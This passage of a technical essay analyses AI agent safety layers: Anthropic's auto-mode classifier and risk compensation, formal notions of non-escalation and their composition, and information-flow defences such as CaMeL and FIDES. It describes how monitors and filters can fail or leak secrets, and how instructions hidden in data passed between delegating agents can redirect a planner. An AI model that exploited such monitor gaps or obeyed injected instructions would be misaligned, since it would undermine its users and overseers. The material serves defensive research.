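Some customers have described how they delegate more work with auto mode. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload," he said. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, an engineering manager said that employees no longer had to monitor their agents for hours. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their accounts don't show how common this kind of use is.

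### How much more delegation would cancel the benefit

In the study of paid testers, 86.4% of the dangerous commands got past people and 11% got past the classifier. At those rates, an agent would have to attempt about 785 dangerous commands with the classifier before as many got through as in 100 attempts under manual approval.

More generally, let $N$ be the number of dangerous attempts, $m$ the share that get through and $s$ the average harm that each of those causes. With the subscript 0 for manual approval and 1 for auto mode, total harm is the same when

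$$N_0m_0s_0=N_1m_1s_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{N_1}{N_0}=\frac{m_0}{m_1}\cdot\frac{s_0}{s_1}$$

If the average harm is equal, the break-even point is $0.864/0.110\approx 7.8$. Dangerous attempts would have to rise almost eightfold before the benefit disappeared.

The result depends heavily on how good the previous review was:

| Previous arrangement | Missed before | Missed by the classifier | Break-even increase |
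|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, all sessions | 86.4% | 11% | 7.8 times |
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 11% | 8.6 times |
| No approval at all | 100% | 11% | 9.1 times |
| Paid testers, with the classifier's miss rate from March | 86.4% | 17% | 5.1 times |
| A careful reviewer (invented) | 10% | 11% | 0.9 times |

For careful reviewers, the classifier would increase harm slightly even if the amount of work stayed the same. Anthropic called auto mode a possible regression for this group.

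The calculation assumes that real users are as inattentive as the testers and that real dangerous actions are as easy to recognise as the planted commands. Ji and colleagues' results show how much the second assumption matters. The calculation also assumes that a person reviewed every dangerous action before auto mode and that the classifier reviews every one now. In practice, many users had turned prompts off, and auto mode doesn't review ordinary project edits.

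Equal severity is another doubtful assumption. If an agent makes a mistake at 11 p.m. and nobody looks until morning, it may build on that mistake for hours. If each missed action did twice as much harm, the break-even point would fall from 7.8 to 3.9. But the classifier may be especially good at catching the worst actions, which would raise the break-even point. The flagged sessions partly support this, since manual approval had more unrequested harm at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

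Although nine is more than 7.8, the ninefold increase in uninterrupted work doesn't by itself wipe out the benefit, because the calculation depends on the total number of dangerous attempts. A developer who works with an agent for eight hours has used it for eight hours, whether the interruptions come every five minutes or every 45.

Suppose the developer used to run one session for eight hours a day and now runs four at once, plus one for seven hours overnight. The agents then work 39 hours a day instead of eight. If dangerous attempts rise in proportion, there will be 4.9 times as many. Harm would still fall by 38% with an 11% miss rate, but by only about 4% with the 17% miss rate from March. If dangerous attempts rose by only 25%, as pull requests did, harm would fall by 84% with the 11% miss rate.

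### Safer review or a reason to delegate more

On one reading, auto mode is a safer replacement for a check that had mostly stopped working. People approved almost everything, many had switched the prompts off, and the testers missed most of the dangerous commands. A user who ran Claude Code with no checks and keeps giving it the same work is almost certainly safer with the classifier.

The other reading is that the classifier gives people a reason to delegate work they would previously have supervised, which increases the agent's authority but not its capability. Anthropic intended this from the start, since it announced auto mode as a way to run longer tasks with fewer interruptions.

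The two readings are compatible, and which matters more depends on how strongly people respond to protection. Researchers in other fields call this response risk compensation and have argued about its size for decades. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because better-protected drivers took more risks and endangered pedestrians. Researchers in Munich later found that taxis with anti-lock brakes didn't have fewer accidents than taxis without them, and that drivers with the brakes took corners more sharply.

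Other studies found little or no such response. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) found that seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars without a significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks.

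These findings are a reason not to assume that people will cancel out the benefit of every safeguard. But auto mode removes the main limit on how many agents a person can use at once, the attention needed to answer the agents' prompts. A seat belt doesn't free the driver to do anything else, and a driver can drive only one car at a time. Delegation could therefore grow much more than risky driving does.

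Some users still approve actions manually for some tasks. Zhou switches to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each action himself when he works on production systems, which customers depend on. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes to such systems.

This precaution relies on users recognising a high-stakes task before they start it. An agent that begins with harmless research may later propose a change to a production system, and by then the user may be asleep. Experienced users can write rules that restrict such actions, as Nuro's engineers do for the most dangerous commands. New users are less likely to know that they should, and since August many have started in auto mode without choosing it.

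## Ways to state that a layer adds nothing dangerous

Auto mode can block more dangerous commands than people do and still give an agent more freedom. Anyone who claims that a safety layer "adds nothing dangerous" therefore has to say what they mean by "adds". The general term is non-escalation, meaning the layer does not enlarge a stated set of capabilities, authority or risks. There are at least six ways to make this precise. In the formulas, $B$ is the base system and $L$ is the same system with the layer.

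### Trace inclusion

A trace is one complete sequence of actions that a system can produce, such as reading a file, writing a summary and emailing it. If $T(S)$ is the set of all traces of a system $S$, trace inclusion means that every trace of the layered system was possible before:

$$T(L)\subseteq T(B)$$

A layer that stops an agent halfway leaves an unfinished sequence of actions, which the base system might never have produced as a complete trace. The definition therefore also has to count prefixes, the beginnings of the base system's traces. But prefixes can be harmful. If the layer stops an agent after it takes a customer's payment but before it orders the goods, the sequence is a prefix of an ordinary sale, but the customer has lost money.

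Trace inclusion is useful because it preserves every safety property. A safety property here is a rule that some identifiable bad thing never happens during a run, such as sending a message after reading a private file. If the base system never breaks the rule, the layered system can't break it either.

Checking trace inclusion requires knowing everything that both systems can do, which is feasible for some small programs. But for a language model's text, the property rules out little, because the model could already produce almost any text. The check would not have flagged RLHF, which mainly made useful answers more frequent.

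### Monitors that can only stop a program

The simplest way to get trace inclusion is to build a layer that can only stop the system. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they have to decide from what has happened so far, without information about the program's future or other possible runs.

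Schneider describes these monitors as security automata, machines with a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file:

1. The automaton starts in a state called "no file read", in which the program may send messages.
2. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to the state "file read".
3. In that state, the program may do anything except send a message.
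4. If it tries to send one, the automaton has no permitted move, and the monitor terminates the program before the message goes out.

This works only if the monitor detects every way of reading a file and sending a message, and Schneider warns that some may be deeply hidden. An agent that can run shell commands has many ways to send data. The monitor must also be protected from tampering by the program and be able to prevent whatever the rule forbids. For example, it can't enforce a rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it can't stop time from passing.

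Schneider also considered monitors that notify the program of a violation and let it try something else. This would not change which policies monitors can enforce, but it matters for trace inclusion because an agent that learns of a block may try a command it would never otherwise have used. This can happen even if the monitor replies only "allowed" or "denied", as it does in the formal model of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026).

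### Monitors that edit what a program does

Many guardrails change actions as well as stopping them. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extends Schneider's theory to cover such guardrails by treating a monitor as an editor of the program's sequence of actions. It distinguishes four kinds of automaton, which correspond roughly to common guardrails.

| Automaton | What it can do | Similar guardrail |
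|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop the program | A classifier that cuts off an answer and ends the run |
| Suppression | Stop the program or drop single actions | A rate limit that skips excess tool calls |
| Insertion | Stop the program or add actions | A step that asks the user to confirm a risky call |
| Edit | All of these, so it can also replace actions | A filter that rewrites the text of a tool call |

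*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses an edit automaton for agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. The automaton covers the last three guardrails in the table. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), the guardrail suppresses a piece of a streamed answer before the user sees it.

Removing an action can create a new trace, just as inserting one can. Suppose an agent always backs up a database before deleting old records. A privacy filter drops the backup because it would copy personal data, and the agent continues. The resulting trace contains a deletion without a backup, which the base system never produced. Dropping single actions is therefore riskier in this respect than ending the run.

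Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can, in theory, enforce any property of finite runs that can be checked one run at a time. The automaton holds back every action until the sequence so far satisfies the property, then releases the whole sequence. In one of their examples, a customer takes apples and pays for them, and the automaton releases the two actions only together.

An agent usually can't work this way, because it needs the result of one action to choose the next. For interactive programs, Ligatti and colleagues recommend a stricter standard under which the monitor immediately forwards each action of a valid run. Under that standard, if the program can attempt any sequence of actions, even edit automata can enforce only safety properties. A guardrail that can rewrite an agent's actions may therefore enforce no more rules than one that can only stop the agent.

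*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists four other ways agents make the theory harder to apply: monitors may misjudge actions, effects may be irreversible, actions can carry unlimited data, and untrusted text can steer what the agent proposes. Two of the paper's example policies illustrate the first problem. To enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient, a monitor needs only a record of payments and some arithmetic, but a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires a judgment about what counts as personal data. If a classifier makes that judgment, the monitor enforces a ban on the emails the classifier flags, and a proof about the monitor doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes.

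### Capability inclusion

A developer may not mind new traces as long as they don't let the system do anything forbidden. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, offers a way to write this down. A system starts with a set of capabilities $A$, and rules state which capabilities together produce others. In a travel example, an agent that can optimise prices and check visa requirements can also book a flight. The closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ contains everything the system can reach by applying the rules repeatedly. If $F$ is the set of forbidden capabilities, capability inclusion means

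$$\mathrm{cl}_L(A_L)\cap F\ \subseteq\ \mathrm{cl}_B(A_B)\cap F$$

The subscripts matter because a layer can add rules as well as capabilities. Capability inclusion allows a dangerous base system to stay as dangerous as it was, so it is a weaker condition than Spera's definition of safety, which requires that the system reach no forbidden capability.

The MegaSyn toxicity model let the software pick out the most toxic candidates, so it would have failed this check, but only if somebody had put that task on the forbidden list and written down the rule that produces it. Making these lists is much harder than calculating the closure from them, which a computer can do quickly, in time roughly proportional to the size of the rules.

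### Authority inclusion

Authority is easier to list, because computer systems already keep records of who may do what. Schneider represents a right as a triple $(p,o,r)$, which means that a person or program $p$ has the right $r$ to an object $o$. Let $\mathrm{Auth}(S)$ be every such triple that can hold at some point while the system runs. Authority inclusion is then

$$\mathrm{Auth}(L)\subseteq \mathrm{Auth}(B)$$

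Adding the Trivy scanner to LiteLLM's build pipeline introduced the triple (Trivy, publishing credentials, read). An authority check would have flagged this triple before any attack, but it would also have flagged Trivy's legitimate right to read the source code. Strict inclusion fails for almost any layer with access of its own, so a reviewer would have to approve some additions and refuse the rest.

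The reviewer needs to know the starting permissions and who can change them. In Schneider's example, a program with control over an object can give other programs rights to it. Changes that only remove rights are safe in this respect. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a monitor whose state is the set of tools an agent may use. If such a monitor can remove tools but never add any, the agent can't gain a tool it didn't start with.

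A list of permissions can still miss authority that a program exercises through another program, such as a wrapper that quotes from a protected folder. To catch this, the reviewer must also record what each program passes on.

### Attack-surface ordering

Outsiders may gain new ways into a system even if its own authority stays the same. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, describe the attack surface with three sets:

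- $M$, the methods, or pieces of code, that receive data from outside or send data out, directly or through other code
- $C$, the channels that connect outsiders to the system, such as network sockets
- $I$, the stored data that both the system and an outsider can use, such as files and cookies

A layer adds nothing to the attack surface if

$$M_L\subseteq M_B,\qquad C_L\subseteq C_B\qquad\text{and}\qquad I_L\subseteq I_B$$

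Manadhata and Wing call one attack surface larger than another if it includes everything in the other and at least one more item. They prove that the system with the larger surface has more potential attacks if the two systems are otherwise alike and run in the same environment. A "potential attack" is any sequence of events in which data enters or leaves the system, so most may be harmless, and the theorem doesn't show that a successful attack is more likely.

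This ordering would have flagged the Symantec scanner, whose code for unpacking email attachments was a new method that received outside data. It would also flag nearly every filter, because even a filter that sits behind an existing input adds code that handles outsiders' text.

Some changes don't fit the ordering. If a gateway closes ten network channels and adds one method, neither surface contains the other. To compare such systems, Manadhata and Wing weigh each item by the damage an attacker could do with it and the effort needed to reach it. Code that runs with full administrator rights counts for more than code with few rights. An earlier method, by Michael Howard of Microsoft, relied on experts to choose the weights. By that measure, Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack surface of seven Windows versions, which was consistent with its resistance to some well-known worms. Neither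 method counts bugs, so a small surface can still contain a serious one.

### Noninterference

A system can also leak a secret without giving anyone new access. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed noninterference as a test for such leaks. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, the idea became a formal basis for military systems that separate levels of classified information.

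Let $w$ be a sequence of commands from various users. Let $P_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from a group $G$ removed, and let $w_u$ be what user $u$ sees at the end. The group $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if

$$[[w]]_u=[[P_G(w)]]_u\quad\text{for every sequence } w \text{ and every user } u \text{ in } G'$$

In words, the second group sees exactly what it would have seen if the first group had done nothing.

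This definition concerns one system. To compare two, let $I(S)$ be the set of pairs $(G,G')$ such that group $G$ can affect what group $G'$ sees in system $S$. The layer adds no new interference if $I(L)\subseteq I(B)$. This comparison records whether information flows but not how much. It would not have flagged the company that published a second average salary after deleting one employee's record. The first average already depended on that employee's salary, so the pair was already in $I(B)$, even though the second average let readers work out the salary exactly.

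Checking noninterference requires tracing every route from the secret to the observer. Information-flow control does this by labelling data with its source and keeping the labels attached as the data moves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that this is difficult for agents because a language model's input mixes text from several sources, and it is hard to decide which parts to label and track separately. Treating the whole answer as secret whenever any of the input was secret would be cautious, but it could stop the agent from doing legitimate work. As one possible direction, the paper suggests estimating how much each source contributed.

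### A filter that reveals a secret bit

Suppose a clinic's assistant answers every question about opening hours with "We open at nine." The clinic's records contain a secret bit $s$, which is 1 if a certain person is a patient and 0 if not. Somebody then adds a badly designed privacy filter that blocks the answer exactly when $s=1$.

| Secret bit | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
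| $s=0$ | "We open at nine." | "We open at nine." |
| $s=1$ | "We open at nine." | No answer |

The filter only stops some runs and adds no new text, so trace inclusion holds if prefixes count as traces. But anyone who knows the filter's rule can ask about the opening hours and learn whether the person is a patient. Without the filter, the answer was the same whether or not the person was a patient.

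Noninterference fails because a staff member's action can change what a customer sees. Suppose the bit starts at 0, a staff member sets it to 1, and a customer asks the question. The customer gets no answer. If we remove the staff member's command from the sequence, the customer gets "We open at nine."

The other properties give mixed results. Authority inclusion catches the filter only if no part of the assistant could already read the records. The attack surface stays the same if existing code carries out the check. Capability inclusion and tests of measured risks catch the leak only if somebody thought to look for it.

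Conversely, a layer that holds a database password and never uses it fails authority inclusion but can satisfy noninterference, because the password doesn't affect anything that anyone sees.

Schneider's theory explains why removing runs can create a leak. Whether one run reveals a secret depends on what would have happened in other runs. The unfiltered assistant hides the bit by giving the same answer for both of its values. The filter removes one of those runs, so the observer can tell the two cases apart. A monitor that sees only the current run can't enforce exactly the policy "reveal nothing about the secret", but it can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the same result, such as never sending anything after reading the records. Similarly, *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that standard step-by-step methods of software development preserve safety properties but tend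 not to preserve this kind of security.

Fixing the clinic's filter would require it to decide without using the secret, for example by looking only at the question and the proposed reply. Rewording the refusal wouldn't fix it, because the customer would still notice the missing answer.

### Risk dominance

Risk dominance sets aside what a system could do and compares test results. Like Meng and colleagues, it describes a system by a list of risk scores, $r_1$ to $r_n$. The layer passes if no score rises by more than a stated margin:

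$$r_i(L)\le r_i(B)+\varepsilon_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

Each risk needs its own margin $\varepsilon_i$, because the scores measure different things. A rise of 0.02 in the share of harmful instructions a model follows isn't comparable to a rise of 0.02 in the average toxicity of its language. Someone also has to decide how much extra risk is acceptable, since no formula can determine it.

This property is the easiest of the six to apply to a large language model, since it needs only tests and both versions of the system, but it covers only the risks someone measures. If the only privacy test had been direct requests for private information, the Mistral model with Safe Unlearning would have passed. With the email extraction test included, it would have failed at any margin below about 0.2.

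### What the definitions leave out

Capability inclusion and risk dominance both need a list that nobody can complete. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to list every risk of a language model, and the same is true of its capabilities. New uses turn up after release, sometimes because a user finds a better prompt or connects a new tool. A developer can therefore honestly claim only that the layer added no forbidden capability from a particular list, under the conditions they tested.

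Even for a listed capability, saying that a model "can do it" requires a threshold for success. Suppose training raises a model's success rate at a forbidden task from 5% to 60%. If the threshold is a 50% chance of success in one try, the training added a capability. If it is a 50% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, the model already had the capability, since $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$. The threshold should reflect how many tries a real attacker could make.

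Probabilities cause a further problem for trace inclusion. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good, 39% are rude, and 1% are polite but dangerously wrong. A filter rejects the rude answers and draws new ones from the same model, with the same prompt, until one passes. The share of dangerously wrong answers that users receive becomes

$$\frac{0.01}{0.60+0.01}\approx 1.6\%$$

Every one of these answers was possible before, so trace inclusion holds, but users now get dangerously wrong answers about 64% more often. A filter that returned nothing in place of a rude answer would have left the rate at 1% of requests. A better property for such systems limits the probability of a set $D$ of dangerous traces:

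$$\Pr_L(D)\le \Pr_B(D)+\varepsilon$$

Noninterference needs a similar change, because a model can give two different answers to the same question even when no secret is involved. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for describing agents, uses a probabilistic version. Roughly, the probability of each thing an observer might see should be the same whatever the secret is. The paper's guarantee is also "termination-insensitive", which generally means that it doesn't cover what people can learn from whether a program finishes. Such a guarantee could fail to rule out a leak through the clinic's filter if the filter blocked answers by making the program hang.

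The six properties compare $B$ and $L$ on the same work, so they don't account for changes in how people use the system. Manadhata and Wing explicitly require the same environment. But a layer that people trust can lead them to delegate more, as some users of auto mode do when they leave agents running overnight. A fuller comparison would set the base system with its old workload, $(B,W_B)$, against the layered system with its new one, $(L,W_L)$. Nobody can determine $W_L$ from the software or know it before people start using the layer. An organisation can still limit it, for example by keeping the number of parallel sessions fixed until it has seen how often the layer fails.

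## Which combinations provably keep these properties

Most systems have several safety layers, so a proof about one layer is of limited use unless it still holds after a developer adds another. The simplest positive result is for trace inclusion. Layers that can only stop a system never give it a new trace, however many are stacked.

### Stacking filters that can only stop a system

Suppose filter $i$ accepts a set $A_i$ of action sequences and ends the run as soon as the next action would take the sequence outside that set. If $T(B)$ is the base system's set of traces, including prefixes, a system with $n$ such filters has the traces

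$$T(L)=T(B)\cap A_1\cap A_2\cap\cdots\cap A_n$$

The proof follows a run one action at a time. Before the first action, the base system is in the same state with or without the filters, so it proposes an action it could have proposed without them. If every filter accepts the action, it goes ahead, and the system is again in a state it could have reached without filters. If any filter rejects the action, the run ends. The filtered system can therefore produce a sequence exactly when the base system can produce it and every filter accepts it at every step.

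Adding another filter can therefore only remove traces, and the order of the filters makes no difference. If each filter enforces a safety rule, the stack enforces all of them. Stacking filters also produces more false positives, since five filters that each stop 2% of harmless runs could together stop up to 10%.

The result depends on three conditions:

- The filters have no side effects, such as writing files or using up memory that the system needs.
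- The filters give the base system no new input, not even the reason for a block.
- No later component treats silence as permission.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a company's payment software waits ten seconds and then pays unless a fraud monitor objects. The company adds a privacy filter that blocks any message from the monitor containing an account number. The monitor detects a fraudulent payment and sends an objection that includes the account number. The filter blocks it, so the payment software receives no objection and makes the payment.

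The whole system can now make a payment that it would previously have stopped, even though the monitor works on its own and the filter has only reduced what the monitor can send. To rule this out, the component receiving the messages has to be monotone, meaning that receiving fewer messages never lets it do more. Payment software that waits for an explicit approval meets this condition, because a lost message can only prevent a payment.

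The proof also covers only trace inclusion. The clinic's privacy filter meets all three conditions and still reveals who is a patient.

### Capabilities that become dangerous together

Scanners and gateways usually add abilities of their own, so the stacking proof doesn't apply to them. Spera shows why checking such components one at a time isn't enough.

Suppose an agent can send web requests ($w$), and its owner adds a scanner that can read private files ($r$). The only rule is that a system with both $w$ and $r$ can send private files out ($f$), which the owner has forbidden. Each closure in the table is the result of applying this rule until nothing changes.

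| Component | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Reaches $f$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $\{w\}$ | $\{w\}$ | – | No |
| Scanner alone | $\{r\}$ | $\{r\}$ | – | No |
| Both | $\{w,r\}$ | $\{w,r,f\}$ | $\{w,r,f\}$ | Yes |

Spera's theorem is that safe sets of capabilities are not closed under union. With $F$ as the forbidden set, there are sets $A$ and $B$ for which

$$\mathrm{cl}(A)\cap F=\varnothing,\quad \mathrm{cl}(B)\cap F=\varnothing,\quad\text{but}\quad \mathrm{cl}(A\cup B)\cap F\neq\varnothing$$

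If every rule requires just one capability, combining two sets of capabilities $A$ and $B$ adds nothing that couldn't already be reached from one of them alone. Formally, $\mathrm{cl}(A\cup B)=\mathrm{cl}(A)\cup\mathrm{cl}(B)$, where $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ is the set of capabilities reachable from $A$, so checking $A$ and $B$ separately is enough.

The proof, which Spera calls "intentionally minimal", uses three capabilities and one rule. Spera also acknowledges that the phenomenon is old, since security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless-looking privileges. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents and connect it to a practical check.

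That check is fast enough to repeat on the whole system whenever someone adds a layer. With $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules that each need at most $k$ capabilities, it takes time proportional to $n+mk$. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four requirements each, that is about 21,000 steps. Removing a capability never requires a new check, because every subset of a safe set is safe.

Two other complexity results in the paper appear to be wrong, although the main theorem doesn't depend on them. One concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any single capability is removed. Spera claims that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would mean no fast method exists unless P = NP. But the definition provides a fast method, which is to compute the closure of the whole set and then compute it again with each capability left out in turn. For a set of 50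 capabilities, that takes 51 runs.

The other claim is that detecting whether a combination produces anything new is P-complete, which would probably make the work hard to divide among many processors. But detection only requires following the rules with one requirement as far as they go, then checking whether any single rule with several requirements adds something. The first step is an ordinary graph search, which is easier to divide.

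Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still be impractical. If a forbidden capability needs 20 ingredients and there are two ways to get each, there are at least $2^{20}$ such sets, or about a million.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) showed that the closure is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a logic language that database researchers have used for decades. Existing methods can therefore update the result when a rule changes, instead of recalculating everything. The follow-up repeats the doubtful coNP claim.

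To find out how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several capabilities together. The rate was 47.4% in one benchmark, where software inferred the dependencies, and 36.5% in the other, which came with labels. Two people checked a tenth of the sequences, and a replication on two more benchmarks was pending. Most of these dependencies are presumably harmless, such as needing a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, so the 42.6% figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous.

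The method needs the rules in advance, and it also treats everything as one shared pool. A scanner that reports only "safe" or "unsafe" to the agent is much less dangerous than one that quotes what it read, so someone has to write rules that distinguish the two.

### When permissions can change

Spera's calculation always finishes because the list of capabilities is fixed. Real systems can create new accounts and files and pass rights between them, which makes the problem much harder.

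In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman described an access-control system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and rights in the cells. Commands can add or delete rights, rows and columns when certain rights are present. They asked whether a given right could ever appear in a cell that didn't already contain it.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. The rights in the table can represent a computer's memory, and the commands can represent its program, so a particular right leaks if and only if the program halts. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

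Some systems are still predictable. An algorithm can answer the question if each command makes only one change, or if commands can't create new rows and columns. A safety layer that can only revoke rights is easy to analyse, but one that creates accounts and grants them permissions may not be. This is a good reason to restrict what a layer can do with permissions before trying to prove anything about it.

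### When noninterference survives

Two systems that don't leak secrets on their own can leak them when connected. In *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties*, McCullough (1988) proved this for a version of noninterference that allows random behaviour.

In a simplified form of McCullough's example, two components receive and send secret messages. At the same moment, each publishes whether it has handled an odd or even number of them. Each component also sends a random number of messages of its own, so what it publishes reveals nothing about how many came in.

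The components can be connected so that everything one sends goes to the other and messages from outside enter only the first. If they have exchanged four messages and three have come from outside, the first component has handled seven and publishes "odd". The second has handled four and publishes "even". Because the answers differ, an observer learns that the number of outside messages was odd. The random messages no longer hide this, because they appear in both counts.

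McCullough proposed a stricter property, restrictiveness, that does survive such connections. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions*, McLean (1994) later worked out more generally which connections are safe. A large family of secrecy properties generally survives when systems run side by side or when one feeds the next in a chain. These properties generally don't survive feedback, where a system's outputs return to it as inputs, or refinement, where a developer removes some of the system's possible behaviours.

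Both exceptions matter for AI agents because agents work in a feedback loop, and a filter that blocks some runs, like the clinic's, is a refinement. So proving secrecy separately for the model and the filter doesn't prove it for the agent.

### Guarantees that do combine

Differential privacy combines well because it measures leakage and lets the amounts add up. A method $M$ for publishing results is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of possible results,

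$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that changing one person's record barely changes how likely any result is. If two releases use the same records with separate random noise, their limits on this change, $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, multiply to give $e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$. A hospital that publishes one statistic with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and another with $\varepsilon=0.3$ therefore has a total privacy loss of at most 0.8, so changing one patient's record can make any pair of results at most $e^{0.8}\approx 2.2$ times as likely.

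The guarantee still holds after many releases, but it weakens with each one. Ten releases at 0.5 add up to 5, and a bound of $e^5$, about 148, offers little protection. A safety layer that learns from private data therefore has to share a privacy budget with everything else that uses the data. The definition covers an observer who knows every other record, so comparing releases, as with the two salary averages, can't reveal more than the total permits.

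In an assume-guarantee contract, a component guarantees certain behaviour as long as its surroundings meet stated assumptions. To combine two components, an engineer checks that each one's guarantees satisfy the other's assumptions. The payment system's contract would guarantee that it pays only legitimate bills, provided every objection reaches it. The privacy filter doesn't guarantee that it will deliver objections, so this check would have found the problem before any money left.

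Circular contracts, in which each component promises to behave correctly only if the other does, need more care because both could misbehave without breaking their contracts. For safety rules, the usual solution is a step-by-step argument that requires each component to behave correctly at the next step if the other has done so up to now. A contract is also unreliable if its list of assumptions is wrong or incomplete, and it's difficult to write a precise promise about what a language model will say.

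In an object-capability system, the approach Miller and Shapiro advocate, a program can use an object only if it holds an unforgeable reference to that object. A program gets references when it starts, by creating objects, or from another program that already has them. If no chain of references leads from a text filter to the network, the filter can't reach the network, whatever its code does. Adding another component can change this only if the component receives references that connect the filter to the network.

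A reviewer can therefore find an upper limit on each program's authority by following the references, without understanding the programs. But this limit holds only if programs can reach resources solely through those references. Ordinary Python code can usually open any file that its user can open, so a guardrail installed as a Python package doesn't get this protection automatically.

### Information-flow rules for AI agents

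Since 2025, researchers have built agents that label data and restrict where it can go. *SPA* (2026), one such design, traces the two basic rules to classic computer security: sensitive data shouldn't reach unauthorised people, and untrusted data shouldn't influence actions that require trustworthy inputs. Neither rule requires judging whether a text looks malicious.

A summary's labels come from the labels of the documents it summarizes. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. For trust, the summary's label includes everyone who could have written either document, because any of them could have influenced the summary.

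CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses these ideas against prompt injection:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. It never sees emails, web pages or other outside text.
2. A second model reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

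Outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity and finds that it doesn't hold when CaMeL agents delegate tasks to one another, even though each agent follows its own rules. The first agent correctly handles outside text as data, but then includes it in a request to a second agent. The second agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so instructions hidden in the text can change its plan.

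They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents lacks the guarantee if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their repair sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

They tested it with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with the repair. Most of the successes without CaMeL were against two older models, and none were against GPT-5.5. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. All of these tests left CaMeL's data policies off, so they are weak evidence of what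 the full system would block.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft. It stores sensitive or untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass to tools without reading. They proved that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which prevents an agent from copying secret data to a public place but doesn't prevent it from revealing secrets through its choices. For example, FIDES can stop an agent from emailing a medical record. But if the agent looks up a cancer clinic only when the record mentions cancer, anyone who sees the search can infer that the record mentions it.

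Full noninterference would close this gap, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. Their proof also assumes that the model is deterministic and that tools label data correctly. The wider design treats user messages and tool descriptions as trustworthy.

FIDES can also let the planner see a yes-or-no answer about hidden data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. One answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. But fourteen answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, since $2^{14}=16{,}384$ exceeds the 10,000 possibilities. A policy should therefore limit the number of answers as well as the size of each one.

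The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. There were 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 21 against FIDES with its checks off, and none against FIDES with them on. But the researchers had marked every data field the attacks used as untrusted, so zero is what we should expect if the software works. The result doesn't show how well an organisation would label its own data.

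With GPT-4o, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks without policy checks, and FIDES completed 50% with them, weighting the four groups of tasks equally. The checks accounted for 4.5 to 16.2 percentage points of the loss, depending on the group, and the rest came from the difficulty of working with hidden variables. With the same checks, the ordinary agent completed only 42%. FIDES did better with a stronger reasoning model.

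*The LLMbda Calculus* proves the most general result, a noninterference theorem that covers every program in its language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof-checking system Lean has verified the proof. According to the paper, CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and the one for FIDES covers only a single fixed agent design.

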